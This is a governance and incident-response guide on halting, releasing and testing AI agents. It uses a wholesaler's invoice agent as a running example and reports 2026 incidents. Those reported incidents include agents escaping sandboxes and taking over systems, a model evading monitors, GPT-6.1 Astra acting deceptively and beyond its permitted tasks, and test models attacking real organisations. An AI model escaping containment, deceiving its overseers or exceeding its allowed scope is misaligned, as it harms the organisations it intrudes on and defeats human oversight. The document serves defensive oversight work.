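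The case for halting first depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss to expect if it is real and the agent keeps running during the investigation, and *c* the cost of stopping the agent for that time. Halting is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If stopping the wholesaler's agent for two hours costs £200 in staff time and late fees, and a fraud in those two hours would cost £20,000, halting is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. The clerk's phone call makes that chance far higher than 1%.

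The calculation is different where stopping is dangerous. For an agent that adjusts a hospital's medicine orders, *c* might be a missed dose. A system like this needs a safe way to continue without the agent, such as returning to manual orders, before anyone adds an automatic halt.

False alarms limit which alerts can trigger a halt. The wholesaler's automatic check could raise about eight false alarms a day, even at the low rate Anthropic measured. If each one stopped the agent, somebody would soon disable the halt. The wholesaler should reserve automatic halts for events that have almost no innocent explanation, such as an attempt to pay an account no clerk has approved.

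It can also create such events deliberately. Writing for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. For example, the wholesaler could leave a password for a non-existent bank account in a folder that the agent never needs to open for its work. An agent that tries the password has either gone badly wrong or come under someone else's control, so the software can halt it without waiting for a person to interpret the alert. The advice comes from a post-mortem that Lee co-wrote, and he gives no measured results.

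Attackers may also try to exploit automatic halts. A competitor who learned what stops the wholesaler's agent could halt it every morning. The wholesaler can limit the harm by halting only the affected work. For example, a forged change of bank details would freeze changes to bank details and payments to new accounts, while the agent continued to label mail.

The decision to restart needs its own rule. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing the flaw that the agents had used to take over Artifactory. Nobody in charge had asked why agents on separate tasks were helping one another to get out, and the agents soon found another way. Before a restart, the wholesaler should require a written explanation of the cause and evidence that the explanation is right. Whoever raised the original warning should read it first, since that person is the most likely to notice what it leaves out.

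### A procedure for the wholesaler

The wholesaler can put all this into practice as follows:

1. **Give every alert one named owner.** The owner has stop authority, which is the recognised right to halt a system without first winning anyone's agreement. If the owner does not acknowledge the alert within five minutes, the software passes it to a named deputy.
2. **Set a deadline after which the agent halts by default.** The owner can cancel the halt only by recording why the alert is false. If nobody answers, the agent stops.
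3. **Link related alerts.** Keep one list for each agent, with software alerts, clerks' suspicions and suppliers' complaints together. A new alert goes to its owner with every earlier one that nobody has explained, and a second unexplained alert counts as severe.
4. **Halt the agent from outside its reach.** The command should come from an account and a machine that the agent cannot use, because an agent that steals the administrator's login might otherwise cancel it.
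5. **Confirm the halt from the other end.** Someone checks the payment system and the mail server for new activity, and looks for other copies of the agent.
6. **Let people decide on the restart**, under the rule above.

The right deadline depends on how fast the agent can lose money. Suppose the payment system caps what the agent can pay out without a clerk's approval at £1,000 in any ten minutes. A ten-minute deadline then limits the loss from those payments after an alert to £1,000, and a 30-minute deadline limits it to £3,000. Without a cap, the agent could spend everything in the first minute, before a person could meet any deadline.

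An alert should stay on the list until somebody has explained it, because linking only recent alerts can leave out the one that matters. At OpenAI, about 32 days separated the discovery in late May from the alert on 27 June, so a 30-day limit would have just missed the link between them.

OpenAI's experience also shows why step 5 matters. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the attack had shut down. On 29 July, ten days after the first halts, OpenAI found another version of the model still running and shut it down. It had little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. A small company can have the same problem if an employee copies the agent for a trial and forgets about it.

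### Drills and the time to halt

*The Hugging Face AI Incident Situation*, a guide from the security consultancy FRSecure, advises companies to give every agent a named human owner and a kill switch that they have tested. The test should cover the whole path from alert to shutdown, since a switch that works in two seconds is little use if the alert takes four hours to reach anyone.

For a drill, the wholesaler can plant a harmless alert, such as a report that the agent has tried the fake bank password, and let the staff respond as if it were real. The person running the drill records when the alert appeared, when its owner acknowledged it, when the owner decided what to do, when the agent stopped and when somebody confirmed the stop. The time to halt is the time between the alert appearing and the agent stopping. Recording each step separately shows where the delay is. If the owner takes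 40 minutes to acknowledge the alert and one minute to stop the agent, a faster switch would save at most a minute.

Some drills should happen at inconvenient times. All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend, and the one on 19 July arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its response. The attack on Hugging Face also spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day. The wholesaler's mailbox still receives email at weekends, when the business is closed, so the wholesaler needs either someone on call or an agent that stops on Friday evening.

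Drills should also include the tools staff would use to investigate. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers. The company recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

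The wholesaler should judge itself by its slowest drills, because one Sunday when nobody answered may not show up in an average. It also needs a fair number of drills, because even if ten in a row meet the deadline, the true failure rate could still be about 26%. With one drill a month, bringing that figure down to 5% would take almost five years without a failure. The default halt is easier to test. Every week, the software can raise an alert on a copy of the agent, leave the alert unanswered, and check that the copy stops on time.

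## Assigning authority over releases and pauses

The wholesaler's software can stop the agent when nobody answers an alert, but it can't decide whether a new version should go live. Someone has to decide that while colleagues are waiting, and sometimes they should refuse. An AI developer faces the same decision with far more money at stake, and must also decide when to stop training an unreleased model.

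### Who proposes, refuses, hears appeals and checks

Suppose the wholesaler's manager proposes installing a retrained agent that handles invoices faster. The finance director can refuse the release. If the manager appeals, the owner decides and writes down the reasons. Twice a year the firm's outside accountant picks a few past releases and checks that everyone followed these rules.

The finance director's refusal has to stand during the appeal, because otherwise the manager could install the new version before the appeal is decided. Silence should also count as refusal, or releases will go ahead when a busy finance director hasn't read about them. A clerk who thinks the finance director has approved something unsafe should also be able to appeal to the owner.

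OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's voluntary rules for severe risks, divides the work differently. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisers can object to a release, but the power to refuse it belongs to people who also answer for the company's revenue. This leaves the board committee as the main check on leaders who want to go ahead, though advisers with a veto and no responsibility for the product might block releases too often.

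OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage of a model's life. The advisory group "may" review the conclusions, but an outsider can't tell from that word who decides when the group reviews them.

### The three-lines model

Companies in many industries divide responsibility for risk using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors developed. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI developers. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes a version in which the first line is the department that develops and operates the AI system, the second is a risk management department that keeps the first in check, and the third is internal audit, which verifies the work of both.

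Internal audit is separate from management and reports directly to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. For example, if the risk department reported that a model had passed its deception tests, an internal auditor would ask whether those were the tests the company had promised to run, and whether anyone had left out a bad result.

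| Job | AI developer | Wholesaler that buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system | Research and product teams | Accounts team, manager and administrator |
| Oversee risk | Safety and security staff who can refuse a release | Finance director |
| Audit | Internal auditors who report to the board | Outside accountant who reports to the owner |
| Hear appeals | Board committee | Owner |

The wholesaler can't inspect how the developer trained the model, but it can refuse to install it. That refusal has no effect if the developer replaces the model automatically, so the wholesaler needs a version that stays fixed until the finance director approves a change.

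Schuett argues for the model mostly from how other industries manage risk. He expects it to close gaps in coverage and help boards oversee management, but he warns that companies often implement it badly. For instance, a risk department would not provide much of a check if its bonuses depended on the launch date.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for the first pause. The company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework.

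OpenAI's pause was partial. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping.

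OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company began releasing the model two days later. The company's rules allowed this because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid a release. Even at the highest rating, the decision therefore depends on somebody's judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough.

The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

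Despite OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, the run continued for at least two and a quarter hours after this alert. Perhaps nobody gave the alert the highest priority, the people on duty didn't apply the rule, or they gave the order but the systems were slow to respond. The published accounts don't show which of these happened, but they do show that detection took minutes and that nearly all of the delay came afterwards.

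OpenAI has since dealt with one of those possible causes. In November it announced Control Room, a system that it says can halt the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command, though someone still has to give that command.

OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. This is good evidence that the pause was worthwhile. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

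The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Outsiders can confirm little beyond one of the discoveries, a flaw in the compression tool Brotli, because the project published a record of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every such flaw in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

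### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

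The decision was a sacrifice for OpenAI because the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, which is what customers want from an agent. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI also shelved the model a day before its annual developer conference. In April 2025, by contrast, the company had released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some of its testers felt uneasy.

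OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The press accounts give no test scores and no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before the tests or after seeing the results. The decision not to release it may be temporary, since OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

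### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the change dialled back the earlier language.

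Anthropic argues that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on. The argument is serious because a developer that pauses alone gives up revenue and influence, and may not delay the dangerous capability by much if a rival is a few months behind.

The exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would also judge its own lead. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company may relax its rules because the other has, neither set of rules gives much protection in a race.

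The title of the newsletter Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, went too far, since OpenAI paused voluntarily twice within the next seven months. Both pauses were short, though, and each followed an incident. Anthropic had promised a different kind of pause, which would have lasted until adequate safeguards existed, whatever competitors did.

In August, after OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. AISI's July test gives some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, although its misuse filters were off. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

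### Commercial pressure as a weakness

A threat model for a release should list commercial pressure alongside stolen passwords and forged emails. This pressure can exist without an attacker, and technical controls don't remove it. Control Room can stop a model in 35 seconds, but it can't prevent an executive from choosing not to use it.

Pressure can come from investors and competitors. Axios cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI cited its own pause in September, which it said it had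 made despite the competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's proposal supports the premise of Anthropic's argument, that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. But a developer need not wait for its rivals, and can still hold back one unsafe version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The wholesaler has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the manager's bonus depends on paying invoices on time, the manager will find reasons to install a faster agent. The owner could change the bonus, but keeping the manager out of the decision is easier.

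### Fixed criteria and board committees

A company can better resist pressure by writing down its criteria before the tests. The wholesaler might decide in October that a new agent may propose no more than 2 of 200 planted forgeries as genuine. If the agent proposes 5 in November, the manager has to argue for changing a written rule, which is harder than arguing that 5 is acceptable.

Companies can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. A rewrite can improve the rule, and OpenAI says it wants its new version to cover training as well as release. The wholesaler can guard against changes made to suit a pending release by requiring the finance director's agreement to any new criterion and applying it only to later releases.

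Board committees are harder to assess. OpenAI's long post about the August pause doesn't mention the board committee that oversees its safety decisions, so the public can't tell whether the committee pressed for the pause, approved it or heard about it later. A committee that gets all its information from executives who favour a release will also probably agree with them, which is why Schuett wants auditors who report directly to the board.

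### Staff who report risks

Employees often know about a problem before any committee does, but they need to believe reporting it is safe. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had pressed the company to keep its models' written reasoning visible to people and to work more closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models, and says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Hindustan Times carries the Wall Street Journal's report of their story as *The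 signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Some details are awkward for each side. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not read everything they had sent him. But OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access and that she reported her mistake immediately.

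The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI also claims to have found a "pattern of misconduct" but has given no details in public. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

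He wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Employees would then know which subjects and messaging apps the company allows, and an employer could show that a dismissal had nothing to do with the employee's opinions. The wholesaler could put its rules on one page that names the outside accountant, lists what clerks may show them, and promises that nobody will ask clerks what they discussed.

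### Outside evaluators and auditors

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

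CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

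METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Architecture matters because it was the subject of the dispute at OpenAI, where the dismissed researchers feared that new designs would make models harder to monitor. An evaluator who can't see the design may have to infer that change from how the model behaves.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while banks don't choose their regulators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier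 AI lab." He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that some things would go unreviewed.

Small teams have found real faults, though. According to METR's *Updates* page, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These reviews are the best evidence for any of these remedies. They also fit Krell's objection, since finding several faults in three weeks suggests that there are more.

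An audit checks whether the company kept to its own rules and whether its claims are credible. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR assessed a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning supported its claims, and whether METR agreed with them. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out some evidence that wasn't public.

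Readers need to know about such gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, set a useful example. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

None of these arrangements gives METR the power to stop a release. METR can embarrass a company that ignores a warning, which may be enough to stop the release if the company cares more about its reputation than about the launch.

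### Binding rules and voluntary ones

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to use outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord of September 2026. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that dismissed its evaluators would face only criticism and perhaps the president's anger.

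State laws such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bind developers whether or not they have signed any commitment. The California law took effect in January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

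The protection is narrow. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those an employee may report to, so someone who takes a concern to METR depends mainly on the employer's permission. It also does not cover all staff, although an engineer outside the safety teams may be the one who notices the problem.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the law, while its separate Preparedness Framework sets out voluntary commitments that may go further than the law requires. When judging a safety promise, it matters which document contains it. OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework when it likes, but its legal duties would still apply if it removed them from the Frontier Governance Framework.

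### A register of agents and their owners

Most firms that use AI train no models and have no in-house evaluators, but they can still assign every agent an owner. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, gave examples in October 2026 of registering agents and naming an owner for each. The wholesaler can do the same, although it is not a financial firm.

| | Invoice agent | Payment-reminder agent |
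|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts | A sales assistant who left in June |
| Accounts it uses | Invoice mailbox, payment system | Customer mailbox |
| Version in use | Approved on 3 October | Nobody approved it |
| Who can stop it | Administrator or finance director | Nobody named |
| Last tested stop | 9 November | Never |

In an invented example, a wholesaler's reminder agent began as a trial and has been writing to customers for months. Nobody would know whom to call if it started insulting them. The wholesaler should switch it off until somebody agrees to own it. Naming a junior employee would only determine who gets blamed, so the owner should be someone with the time and authority to refuse a new version.

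A register lists only the agents that people remember to enter. The administrator can look for the rest by comparing the register each month with the company's active logins and its bills from AI providers. An agent that appears on a bill but not in the register has no owner.

### Testing stop authority

A firm can find out in an afternoon and one bad night whether anyone has real stop authority. It needs to answer three questions.

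1. Who can use it at night? Ring the named person at two o'clock on a Sunday morning and ask them to stop a copy of the agent. If nobody answers, the firm has no stop authority at that hour. If the person has to ring a director first, the authority belongs to the director, and the firm should ring the director next time.

2. What would it cost that person? Find out what happened to the last employee who stopped something, especially if the alarm turned out to be false. At the wholesaler, an unnecessary two-hour halt costs about £200. The firm should pay that without complaint and keep it out of the employee's appraisal, since someone who expects a reprimand will wait for more proof.

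3. When did someone last use it? Ask for the date and the log entry. A firm with no halts may have had no serious problems, so compare the answer with the list of alerts. If staff left twenty alerts unexplained last year and never stopped the agent, they probably don't believe that they are allowed to.

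## Agreeing duties with outside testers and affected organisations

The wholesaler can ring its own staff at two in the morning, but it can't make another company's staff stop anything unless they agreed to that beforehand. This matters for the outside tester, who tries twice a year to trick a copy of the invoice agent. The test is harmless only if the copy can't pay anyone or email real suppliers. Nobody will check this if the administrator who made the copy reasonably assumes that the tester will do so before starting, and the tester reasonably assumes that nobody would hand over a copy that was still connected.

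The same thing can happen with the list of systems the tester may attack, or with the logs. A manager who notices such a gap within one company can give someone the job, but two companies have no common manager, so they have to divide the jobs in writing. In 2026, AI models entered the systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection.

### One testing firm, several developers

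Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated company networks in which AI developers measure how well unreleased models can hack. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had gone from one of these exercises into real systems. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular also ran the environment in an OpenAI case reported on 4 August. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* explains that this case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face and from AISI's July test.

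The fullest first-hand account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a batch of records, which it found in August while gathering material for METR.

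Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. It blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. It promised to provide a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*.

Google's test took place in May, but the company confirmed it only on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports an Irregular spokesperson's statement that the firm had notified all the relevant developers in late July. *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times) reports that Google told AFP it had detected the incidents in July. Google may have meant that it investigated them after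 Irregular's warning.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the test environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Wrong assumption | The environment had no internet connection; in one exercise, no real company had the target's name | The environment had no internet connection | The environment had no internet connection, and no real company had the target's name |
| Time unnoticed | About seven months for the oldest incident | Unclear, because press reports don't date the test | About two months |
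| Who found it | Anthropic | Irregular | Irregular or Google, depending on the account |
| What changed | Anthropic paused tests and set new requirements for outside testers | Meta began an investigation | Irregular changed its testing procedures, with Google's involvement |

### Competing accounts of the blame

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". In a misunderstanding, the two companies have different designs in mind, and the tester may build exactly what it intended. In a misconfiguration, they agree on a closed network but somebody sets it up wrongly. A written agreement would prevent the misunderstanding but not the misconfiguration, which somebody has to catch by testing the finished network.

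Some evidence suggests a misunderstanding. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically had internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. But it also says the access in these cases was unintentional, which fits Meta's version better.

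In its August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the clash of names to "human oversight", meaning a slip. The firm usually checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known website. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, was unimpressed. He told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, that the firm had offered three explanations: a failed process, an unavoidable limitation, and a website that might have appeared after the firm designed the test. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would solve only the last of these.

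Irregular also says the trouble came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Both companies could be using "scenario" loosely, but a customer trying to decide whether its own tests were affected needs to know which account is right. Irregular gave no total number of incidents and would not tell The Record whether other clients had the same problem.

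Irregular's best defence is that the incidents were hard to see. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Anthropic's figures support this. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. But somebody could have found out that the network was open with far less work than reading logs, by trying to load a web page from inside it.

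The models may be partly to blame. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned about using unreleased models with reduced safeguards, even for tests. But Google defended its own model, which stopped after identifying the systems as real. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said that the model "acted appropriately", according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

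Anthropic's later research is less reassuring. One of its models had also stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the exercise from various points in the record, that model usually carried on attacking. Anthropic also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now thinks its models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened in a properly closed environment, so an agreement between developer and tester should not depend on the model noticing a mistake that the people missed.

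### An agreement before the test

The wholesaler and its tester can settle most of this in an afternoon. The steps below adapt practices that Anthropic has asked outside organisations to follow when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The steps on names, on counting logs and on the second check go further than Anthropic's list.

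1. Write down the scope. List the machines, accounts and mailboxes that the agent may touch and forbid everything else. Put the same list in the agent's instructions, phrased as an order. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second sentence gives the model no rule to follow if it turns out to be false.
2. Prove that the environment is closed. Before every test, try to reach an outside website, the real payment system and a real mailbox from each machine, including the machines that the agent will attack. Then let the agent itself look for a way out, under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it finds one.
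3. Use names that nobody can own. Internet standards reserve some address endings, such as ".test", which nobody can register. An invented supplier with such an address can't turn out to be a real company. The drawback is that the agent may recognise the exercise more easily.
4. Check that the agent can complete the task. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted area.
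5. Name one person on each side who can halt the test without asking the other side. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so these people need deputies for the night.
6. Share the logs and count them. Both sides should be able to read the agent's actions and the network traffic during the test. Afterwards, the number of logs someone has checked should equal the number of runs. A count like this might have revealed the batch that Anthropic's first search missed.
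7. Have someone who built neither the copy nor the test repeat the second and third steps and sign the result. The person who chose a name or set up a connection is likely to repeat the same mistake when checking it.
8. Decide who will warn an outsider if the test affects one, and how soon.

The second step matters most, because a closed network contains the model regardless of what it believes. Written limits on scope are less dependable. When Anthropic reran parts of its records with added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, but Mythos 5 mostly ignored signs that its surroundings were real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Irregular says that its instructions in the exercise with the clashing name gave the internal addresses of the target, but Anthropic says its prompts did not limit where the models could search.

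The shared logs should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read its models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour, but no publicly known incident of this kind has tested them since. Anthropic has not published results showing whether its outside testers follow the practices.

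Time pressure will work against all of these steps. Irregular says developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. Two hours spent checking the network and the names would take about 4% of the shorter deadline. If the agreement doesn't reserve those hours, somebody will probably skip the checks when a launch is close.

### The Medicare notice

A tester and a developer can sign an agreement, but an organisation that has never dealt with either has no such protection. It may not learn that an agent entered its systems unless the developer chooses to tell it.

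On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no access to patients' records. The company discovered the incident in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, reports that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the incident and at least 29 days after discovering it.

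OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but they did not discuss the incident. The notice was a five-paragraph email to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. In the opening, OpenAI described a security vulnerability it had identified while reviewing its models' activity. An official who skimmed this could easily have taken it for a routine bug report and missed that OpenAI's own agent had used the vulnerability.

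The Australian government was slow too. Information Age reports that nobody noticed the email until the next day and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A faster email from OpenAI would have helped less than it should have, because nobody had arranged for such a message to reach the right people.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, admitting that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have told those affected much sooner. He said staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie*, which cites the BBC's coverage. But a government also has to decide whether to warn the public or call the police. Engineers at a statistics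 portal don't make those decisions, although contacting them would be a sensible way to report a bug.

Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. He said that in the previous week it had told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in testing uses the internet in a forbidden way. The example is encouraging, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose to mention.

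### What the law requires

OpenAI probably broke no Australian reporting rule by waiting to disclose the incident. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, AI companies in Australia may decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

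The government also ordered a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations. These include a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear how long companies will have to report, but those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation next year. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

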